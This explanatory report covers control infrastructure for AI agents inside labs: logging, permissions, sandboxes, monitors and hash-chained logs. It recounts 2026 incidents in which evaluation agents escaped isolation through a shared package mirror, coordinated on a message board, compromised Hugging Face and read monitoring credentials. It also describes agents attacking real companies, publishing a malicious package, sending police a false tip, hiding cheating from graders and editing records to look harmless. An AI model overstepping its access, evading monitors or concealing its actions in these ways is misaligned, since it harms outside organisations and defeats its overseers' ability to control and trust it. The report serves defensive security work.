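# Building control infrastructure inside AI labs: logging, permissions, sandboxes and monitoring as security engineering

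## What is control infrastructure, and why is it security work?

AI control is the set of measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to misbehave. These measures are a safeguard in case AI alignment, the effort to build systems that never attempt such harm, has failed.

Control infrastructure is the set of logs, permissions, sandboxes, monitors and stop mechanisms that AI control depends on. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. By then, security teams had been building most of these tools for decades to protect company computers from thieves, careless staff and disloyal administrators. Research on AI control mostly studies protocols, such as having an older, better-understood model check a newer model's work. These protocols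 work only if a lab can see what its AI systems do and can stop them.

The systems in question are mainly agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools so they can execute code, call services and act over many steps. AI companies already use agents for their own research and engineering.

### One action, from request to stop

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a different learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large a model's updates are at each stage of training) improves a small language model. The agent edits a training script, then requests a run on the company's cluster, its pool of machines with AI chips. The steps that follow vary between labs, and this is a simplified version.

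The request carries a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves identity and carries access rights. If the agent uses the researcher's own credential, its requests are indistinguishable from the researcher's, both to the cluster and to an investigator who reads the records later. Giving the agent a separate identity, linked to the task and to the person who set it, removes that ambiguity.

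A permission system then compares the request with the rights attached to the credential. The usual rule is least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. For this experiment, that might mean read access to one dataset, eight chips for six hours, and no access to the weights of the company's best model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who has them effectively has the model. CSET's example of least privilege is an agent that can propose changes to a company's codebase but can't apply them permanently until a human has reviewed them.

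Once approved by the permission system, the job runs in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Total isolation is rarely practical. The training script needs software packages, so the sandbox can probably reach a package mirror, the company's internal copy of public software libraries. Because many workloads can reach this shared service, it is a possible path between workloads that should stay apart. Operators also restrict egress, the network traffic leaving an environment. CSET points out that frontier models are large, so a cap on the total data moving between data centres makes it harder for an agent to copy itself out. CSET also gives the example of a limit on running time, backed by an automatic hardware shutdown.

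While the job runs, the system writes an action log of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, with time and identity. The log is of little use if the agent can edit it. A log can be tamper-resistant, tamper-evident or both. A tamper-resistant log is hard to change, for instance because it sits on a machine for which the agent has no credential. If a log is tamper-evident, a reader can detect changes to it.

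A monitor reads this activity. It may be a fixed rule, a classifier or another AI model, and it flags what looks unsafe or unauthorised. Three quantities describe how good it is:

- coverage, the share of agent activity that the monitor actually examines
- recall, the share of bad activity that it flags
- the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless activity that it flags by mistake

A hypothetical monitor that examines 90% of activity and flags 80% of the bad activity it examines will catch 72% of all bad activity, assuming bad activity is no more common in the unexamined 10%. That is a poor assumption about an agent that is misbehaving on purpose and has worked out which activity goes unexamined. If the monitor also flags 1% of harmless actions, 100,000 harmless actions a day will produce 1,000 false alarms, which a person or another system has to review.

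The path ends with a human who can stop the run. How soon the human must act depends on how much harm the action could do. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's approach. For low-risk, reversible actions, such as a wasteful training run, the company accepts a delayed review of transcripts followed by quick repair. For high-risk actions, such as an attempt to copy the flagship model's weights, it wants the system to block the action before it executes. Google DeepMind therefore tracks time-to-response alongside coverage and recall.

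Labs also differ on who decides what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole session, can pause it, and alerts the user, who may resume the work if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best, but also wants the result and so may be too willing to resume. Google's prototype escalates findings for human review. The stop mechanism has to withdraw the agent's credential as well as end the job, or the agent can start another job.

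Running these controls together provides defence in depth, which means using several independent controls for the same purpose so that the failure of one does not defeat it. If the permission system mistakenly let the experiment read the flagship model's weights, the egress limit should still keep them inside the data centre, and the log should still record the read. The controls would not be independent if one administrator credential opened the permission system, the log and the monitor, because anyone who obtained it could tamper with all three.

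None of the steps on this path is specific to AI, so much of the work falls to security engineers. "We borrow a lot from security," Shah told Fortune (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). For example, Google DeepMind modelled its list of rogue-agent tactics on ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attackers' methods that the nonprofit MITRE maintains and security teams across industry already use.

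### Why labs need it for their own use of AI

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) limits the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can buy the same model. The wider definition is better for control, because selling a coding model to the public does not make it any safer to use on the training cluster.

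Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives three features that set internal deployment apart. The system may have weaker safeguards than the public product. It has privileged access, and may be able to modify company code, execute commands and interact with critical infrastructure. Its application is also privileged, because the company may use it to build its successors. Acharya and Delaney observe in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them to the public, so staff often work with a model whose behaviour nobody yet knows well.

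Charnock and colleagues collect ordinary examples of AI labs using agents internally. OpenAI's research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development. It reported a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used the preview version, though this is a company's figure about its own product. With gains of that size available, labs can't realistically keep agents away from internal systems altogether.

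The harm an agent could do depends on its access. CSET describes an agent that uses the company's chips to run unauthorised experiments, and another that covertly manipulates the training of later agents so that they share its goals. Google DeepMind lists three kinds of harm: loss of control, for example through a hidden and unmonitored copy of the model; sabotage of work, such as quietly degrading safety research; and direct harm, such as stealing weights or destroying critical assets.

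Apollo Research says only that safeguards may be weaker, and its report is mainly an argument about governance. There is firmer evidence that internal use of a model begins before anyone fully understands it. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August the company was writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability.

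Regulators have begun to ask, in general terms, about companies' internal use of AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model is used in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what a company must disclose about its internal deployments. The choice of controls therefore stays with the company.

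### Agents compared with insiders and outside attackers

Security teams sort human threats by whether the person already has legitimate access, as an insider does, or has to gain it, as an outside attacker does. An AI agent working inside a lab has some features of both.

| | Human insider | Outside attacker | Agent inside a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad, and needed for the job | None, or only what a public interface offers | Potentially as broad as an employee's |
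| Number | Few | Very many | Thousands of copies at once |
| Speed | Human | Fast where automated | Fast, and without breaks |
| Likeness | People differ in motive and skill | Mostly unconnected groups | Copies of one model may fail alike |
| Deterrent | Dismissal, prosecution | Prosecution, if anyone can find them | No personal stake, as far as anyone knows |

Insiders are hard to catch because their actions look like ordinary work. The standard defence, according to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, is to model each user's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. But analysts have to keep retuning the models because normal behaviour changes, and human review of every flag is too slow while an attacker is taking data. Agents make both problems worse. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that they operate under valid credentials and can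 persist for long periods, whereas a human insider needs a motive and has limited attention. CSET considers it infeasible for employees to examine every proposed code change and log entry when a company runs thousands of agents around the clock.

The row on likeness describes a problem with no good human parallel. Companies protect sensitive operations by requiring two people to approve them, which works because two employees seldom share the same grudge or make the same mistake at the same time. Two copies of one model have the same training, so an unusual situation that leads one copy to misbehave may do the same to hundreds, including the copy assigned to review the others. A company that finds one bad employee among a hundred developers can dismiss that person and lose 1% of them, but if it finds a fault in a model that does the work of a hundred developers, any remedy affects all of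 that work.

Some of the differences favour the lab. It can record an agent's written reasoning, which no employer can do with staff, although that text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. It can also replay past sessions with new safeguards in place to see what they would catch, as OpenAI did with a small set of internal sessions in which its model had misbehaved. The similarity between copies of a model also helps, because misbehaviour in one copy is evidence about all the others.

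Companies can treat agents as potential insiders without believing that they are plotting. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, 2026) proposes that companies assess AI misbehaviour and human insiders side by side, looking at the means, motive and opportunity of each. Of the three, motive has the weakest evidence so far. Shah and Flynn ran their monitor over a million coding-agent tasks and report that most flagged events came from misread instructions or excessive eagerness to reach the user's goal. An agent that hid its intentions well would not have been flagged. But careless agents need limits too. CSET mentions one that deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

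### Employee-like access or small locked-down systems

People disagree about how much access agents should have. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes between security from outsiders and security from insiders. Security from outsiders relies on fixed, automated barriers. For example, nothing a Facebook user types into a post must open a stranger's private messages, and no human needs to review the post to ensure this. Security from insiders cannot work that way, because engineers need to change the systems that hold the data. Companies instead rely on code review and on having several people approve sensitive commands, which take human labour.

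Shlegeris claims that security staff at AI companies tend to think of AI agents doing engineering work inside the company as outsiders. They imagine writing small, locked-down systems and letting the agents interact only with those. He expects useful agents to need the wide access that employees have, which leaves too many points of attack for fixed barriers to cover. The lab would then face adversaries with the fine-grained access of insiders and the numbers of outsiders, combining the hard parts of both problems. A reader who agreed with him added a commercial reason to expect this. Humans become the bottleneck wherever agents lack access, so companies are unlikely to build the locked-down version even if it would be safer.

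Shlegeris's account of security staff is based on his own conversations, and he says he is unsure whether agents will need such broad access. His account also no longer describes every lab. Google DeepMind's published plan explicitly treats untrusted agents as potential insider threats, and the company's head of security is one of the two people who announced the plan.

Human developers would ship features faster with full control of the production servers and the customer database, but most software companies refuse them that, mainly for fear of one errant command, and divide the work into roles instead. AI agents should be easier to restrict in this way than people. An agent can request permission separately for each task, down to particular fields in a database, with little delay, whereas an employee who had to ask a thousand times a day would quit. Agents also don't need variety or a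 view of the whole project to stay motivated, so a company can split a job among several agents with different rights. For example, one agent can write and test code in a sandbox while another process decides whether to merge it. Advocates of this approach guess that a company could get 80% of the benefit from 20% of the access. Even as a guess, that is a reason to expect anyone who wants to grant more access to justify it.

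The argument also applies to hardware. The model can run on separate machines from the ones its tools operate on. If the security team strictly isolates the two, any sign of the agent acting on the machines that run the model is grounds for investigation, as it would be with an outside user.

Flynn's position, as Kahn reports it, draws on both sides. He thinks copying a human role's permissions onto an agent doesn't work, because one agent may do tasks that belong to many roles and it can be unclear whom it is working for. He wants access to change with the task, so that an agent might read a database for one workflow and lose that right minutes later in another. Such an agent has narrow access at any moment, but over a month it may access as much of the company's systems as a senior engineer does. The arrangement's safety then depends on how well the permission system can determine what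 each task requires.

This part of the disagreement depends on whether AI research divides into tasks whose access needs someone can state in advance, which a lab could check. Training a small model on a known dataset is such a task. Finding out why a large run keeps crashing may not be, since the fault could be anywhere in the code, the network or the machines. Work on the code of the controls themselves is a harder case still. The design work is unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy and the sharing of incident reports. Shlegeris co-wrote the paper, which discloses that two of the companies represented sell related security services.

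## How did these controls fail in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in its tests had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in software the company relied on. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that should have been closed. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

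OpenAI's case has the fullest public account. Its technical report of 26 August includes a timeline that shows which controls failed and when people inside the company saw signs of trouble but carried on.

### The shared package mirror

OpenAI trains and evaluates models in containers, isolated software environments that it creates for each run. The containers in this incident had no direct internet access and got software packages from an internal mirror running JFrog's Artifactory software. By design, many workloads used the same credential for the mirror.

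The incident centred on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. An internal research model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

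The trouble started in ordinary training runs, before any cyber evaluation. Agents first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the mirror asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror gradually became a message board. The agents didn't need to hack anything to post notes, because the shared credential OpenAI had issued for fetching packages also let them write to the mirror.

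By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. The board and the route to the internet stayed in use through June.

That delay probably made the later incident worse. The research model was in training during these weeks, and the training process rewarded agents when they solved tasks by probing their surroundings. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. A hole in a training environment can therefore teach a model to look for holes, which is a reason to close one quickly even if nothing has leaked.

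### The alert of 27 June and the repairs of early July

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a path into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

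OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. A likely reason is that an evaluation of hacking skill is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert could be mistaken for a sign that the test was working. OpenAI does say such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident.

The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded the mirror and it went down. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons capable of running commands, and concluded that the agents had taken control of the mirror. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt version went online early on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the mirror with the known flaw, and restricted the requests that agents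 could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These repairs fixed the flaw the agents had used, but agents could still reach a service with access to the outside world. The leaders of incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. An internal team had noticed the board in May and on-call staff had identified it in June, but neither finding reached the people who decided whether to resume.

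Agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, and had a new message board by that afternoon. On 9 July an agent gained control of the virtual machine surrounding its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that connection but didn't cover the mirror, and the agent used another flaw to get out that way.

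### The Hugging Face compromise and the shutdown

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tests. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, including 14 in a single public dataset, and posted them to the board. Any agent could then use what another had found, although each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox.

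Between 11 and 13 July they combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

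At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the mirror. The alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. The attack continued while staff investigated. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud store, including master keys for the mirror and credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the monitoring credentials, but because both sets were in one store, a single break-in put two supposedly independent controls at risk. Just before 16:00, agents took over a host machine through a publicly known flaw. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

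On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, cut off the research environment's network access and removed the mirror from it. Its responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, which was how the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

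A lab can't reliably stop a model without a complete list of where it is running. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but another saved version turned up on 29 July, still handling a little traffic.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That would have helped, but some of its staff had known about the message board and the forbidden internet access for more than six weeks. In July, detection came late, but before then the larger failure was how people responded to what they had detected.

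### An open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began searching their records for cases in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. By the next day, the company had found three incidents among 141,006 runs.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three incidents involved environments from an evaluation partner, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, and neither company knew.

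Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The three models involved behaved differently:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
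- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything.

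Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The model had accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026) reports that the model tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise, then attacked a third party's machine. A working way to abandon a task might have prevented the attack.

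Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic has changed its account of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. Anthropic (2026) later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks that the models reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that they were on the real internet, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is closer to the July account and says that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

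The controls need the same repair under either reading. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had spent the spring hardening its other systems but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

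### Permitted internet access at AISI

According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. AISI's incident therefore involved neither an escape nor an accidental connection. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

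In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had terminated every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, though AISI had a far smaller problem, with no agents attacking its own systems.

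The alert came from a tool that happened to recognise one suspicious kind of traffic. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself, so an agent that caused harm over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

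On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases, which it considers less severe. It had extended its review from sealed cyber evaluations to training environments, its staff's own use of Claude, and tests that use real websites. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude had run commands on outside systems through basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on data. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites.

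Several of these cases began with ordinary work. According to the Japanese trade-press report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (ITmedia, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis when a university's online tool returned an error. It found a weakness in the website and ran the calculation on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police an invented sighting in an unsolved homicide. The tip was classed as spam and never reached investigators. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website.

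In the form-filling case, the only safeguard against the agent making a real submission was an instruction. ITmedia reports that Anthropic has suspended internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. Ghaffary describes a narrower restriction, on some types of access during testing. The US government has begun requiring AI companies to notify parties affected by such incidents.

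### Exploited flaws and plain misconfiguration

Among these cases, the models' extraordinary hacking skill explains only part of the OpenAI incident. The agents in that incident found flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Defence in depth is meant for flaws like these, which no check of the settings would have revealed.

Many of the other failures had ordinary causes. Anthropic's four incidents began with network settings that nobody had verified, and testing the connection before each run would have caught them. At OpenAI, the shared credential was a design choice, and the agents did not need to exploit a flaw to start the message board. The host machine they took over on 19 July had a publicly known flaw that a software update could presumably have fixed. AISI's agents used access that the institute had knowingly granted, so the decision to grant it needed correcting.

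Broken or impossible tasks appear in almost all of these accounts. At OpenAI, ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Checking that a task can be solved takes little work compared with rebuilding a cluster, and it removes one common reason for agents to go out of bounds, though some AISI agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

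### How far evidence from evaluations carries

The most serious incidents happened in cyber evaluations, where developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards and told the models to attack something, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday use. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Rates from different evaluations are also hard to compare. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 runs came from one difficult challenge with open internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs probably had no internet connection to misuse.

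Infrastructure failures carry over better to other kinds of work. A shared credential is just as risky when the agent holding it is writing ordinary code, and on-call staff can misjudge an alert from any workload. OpenAI's message board began with a spreadsheet and a missing protein file, and Anthropic's October cases include internal use.

The cases provide less evidence about agents that deliberately hide from their overseers, which is the hardest case for AI control. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. OpenAI's models did try to hide cheating from automated graders, but they discussed it openly in their reasoning, and none of the observed attempts altered the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. AISI's agent went further and edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

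Detection time in the table runs from the first known unauthorised action in each case until someone at the responsible organisation noticed it. For the Hugging Face compromise, it ends on the day OpenAI linked the compromise to its own agents. Records existed in every case, so the delays occurred because nobody read them or nobody acted on them.

| Case | Control that failed | Kind of weakness | Record? | Time to detection | Who noticed first |
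|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board and internet route, from May | Shared credential and shared package mirror | Excessive access, then an exploited flaw | Yes | About two weeks from the first message | An internal team, which did not lead to a shutdown |
| OpenAI: takeover of the mirror, 26 June | Permissions on the mirror; escalation of the alert | Exploited flaw | Yes | One day to the alert; nine days to recognising the takeover | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
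| OpenAI: Hugging Face compromise, 11–13 July | Egress through the mirror, after partial repairs | Exploited flaws | Yes | Nine days | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July |
| OpenAI: attack on its own infrastructure, 9–19 July | Isolation of the mirror and its host; storage of secrets | Exploited flaws, at least one already public | Yes | Ten days, then five and a half hours to the first stopped runs | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
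| Anthropic: three incidents, from April | Network isolation at a partner; live monitoring | Misconfiguration | Yes | Up to about three months | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: fourth incident, January | Network isolation at the same partner | Misconfiguration | Yes, but the first search missed it | About seven months | Anthropic |
| AISI: 25–28 July | Limits on internet use; monitoring of the evaluation | Deliberately open access | Yes | About three days | AISI's security team |
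| Anthropic: cases disclosed in October | Limits on what agents could do on real websites | Mixed, including exploited flaws on outside sites | Yes | Unclear; found in late September | Anthropic |

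## What should be logged, and how is the log protected from alteration?

Investigators had records to work from after each of the 2026 incidents. The value of such records depends on what they cover and whether an agent or administrator could have altered them.

### Six layers of record

An action log usually combines records from several systems, because no single system handles everything an agent does. For instance, the server that runs the model handles its text, while network equipment handles only the agent's traffic.

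| Layer | Typical entry | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and reasoning | The task, later instructions, and the text the model wrote before acting | What instructions the agent received and what it wrote about its plans | Whether the written reasoning reflects how the model decided |
| Tool calls | A command or search, with its result | What the agent tried to do and what came back | What a program did after the agent started it |
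| Identity and access events | A login, a new access token, a refused request | Which credential opened which system | Who was using the credential |
| Network flows | Source, destination, time and size of a connection | That data moved, and how much | What encrypted data contained |
| Host events | A new process, a changed file, a gain in privileges | What ran on the machine | Why it ran |
| Changes to the controls | An edited firewall rule, a new administrator, a disabled monitor | When a safeguard changed, and under which account | Whether anyone had good reason to change it |

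Overlap between layers is useful because one layer can record what another misses. If an agent starts a script that opens 50 connections, the tool-call record contains one command, and the connections appear only in the network record.

At OpenAI, signs of trouble appeared in several of these layers, with network scanning in June, then configuration changes and unusual identity-related requests in July. On 19 July, agents also created load balancers in the company's cloud. Load balancers route outside traffic to internal machines, and OpenAI believes these may have exposed a small part of its research infrastructure to the internet. Traffic through a new load balancer might look legitimate in a flow record alone, so an investigator also needs the record of who created the load balancer.

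OpenAI is setting a common minimum standard for identity, networking and the control plane (the systems that configure and manage all the others) in its research environments. It is also adding sensors to the host machines.

### Attribution

To make an action attributable, each log entry needs to identify the agent that took it, the model version, the task and the person who set the task. If one agent launched another, as OpenAI's models can, the entry also needs the parent's identifier. The system that checks the agent's credential should fill in the agent's identity, because an agent that supplied its own could give a false one.

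When agents share a credential, investigators can't use it to tell which agent made a request. Suppose 10,000 agents use the same credential to fetch software packages from a mirror, and each sends a request every ten seconds. The mirror then receives 1,000 requests a second. An investigator who finds a suspicious file and knows to the second when it arrived still has about 1,000 candidate requests. Network addresses may narrow the search if the mirror recorded them and the agents' containers don't share an address.

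OpenAI had listed poor attribution of models' network activity as one of the risks its research environment was meant to reduce, yet many workloads there shared a credential for the mirror. The company eventually worked out which model had done what, presumably with help from the agents' transcripts.

Separate credentials solve only part of the problem, because an access log records which credential was used, not who used it. OpenAI's agents posted working credentials for other agents to pick up. They also forged administrator credentials that the mirror accepted, so an access log would have attributed their requests to an administrator. Host and network records from the same moment can expose the forgery by tracing those requests to a machine that was running an evaluation.

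### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent's commands run inside the sandbox, but the program that relays them from the model can run outside it. That program should log each command before passing it on, so the entry exists even if the command crashes the sandbox or wipes its disk. Host sensors also need to be separated from the agent. When an OpenAI agent gained control of the virtual machine surrounding its sandbox on 9 July, it could probably have silenced any sensor inside that machine.

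The relay program should then submit entries through a write-only connection, with a credential that lets it add entries but not read, change or delete them. Reads are blocked because any shared place where agents can leave text and read it back can turn into a message board, as OpenAI's package mirror did. Write-only access doesn't stop an agent from flooding the log with junk, so the log service also needs to slow down any agent that sends too much.

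Different people should administer the log and the cluster, so that an agent that takes over a cluster administrator's account gains no rights over the log. The same rule applies to agents that maintain infrastructure and to the company's key stores.

The log should be kept in append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions until a set retention period ends. Most such storage enforces this in software, so someone with enough access to the software or the disks can bypass it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion either, and that only write-once hardware can, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

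OpenAI's investigation offers some evidence that agents struggle to alter records kept out of their reach. When its models tried to hide cheating from automated graders, they sometimes tried to delete or alter their own outputs or message logs. No observed attempt to manipulate the record of their tool use affected the logs that graders and monitors received. The company found little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

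The attempts were easy to find because the models wrote openly about the deception, and a similar review could miss a model that wrote nothing about its plans. OpenAI doesn't explain how it collects these logs, so outsiders can't tell which safeguard protected the logs. The attempts targeted graders, so they didn't test whether the log store would withstand an agent with administrator rights.

### The hash chain

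The measures so far make a log tamper-resistant, but whoever administers the log store may still be able to change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find two pieces of data that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

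hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. The table shows a log of three entries in which someone later alters e₂. The four-character fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| | Original entry | Stored fingerprint | Entry after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
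|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 09:00 agent 17 opens dataset A | 4c1a | Same | 4c1a |
| e₂ | 09:01 agent 17 copies model weights | 9e07 | 09:01 agent 17 reads documentation | 1f66 |
| e₃ | 09:02 agent 17 ends job | 52bd | Same | c830 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 1f66 for e₂ where the log has 9e07, which reveals the change. The fingerprint of e₃ no longer matches either, although nobody altered e₃, because that fingerprint is computed partly from the fingerprint of e₂.

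A careful forger would replace the stored fingerprints too, so the forged chain would be consistent. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final fingerprint, 52bd, kept somewhere the forger can't reach. That one value protects every entry before it, so a lab can protect a very long log by regularly copying a few bytes to another system.

Schneier and Kelsey considered a harder case, where an intruder may take over the machine that writes the log. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to compute an authentication code, a value that only someone with the key can produce, over the latest link in the chain. It then replaces the key with its hash, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and destroys the old key. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who captures the current key can't work out earlier keys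 or forge earlier entries. The trusted machine still has A₀ and can recompute every key to check the log. The intruder can delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact.

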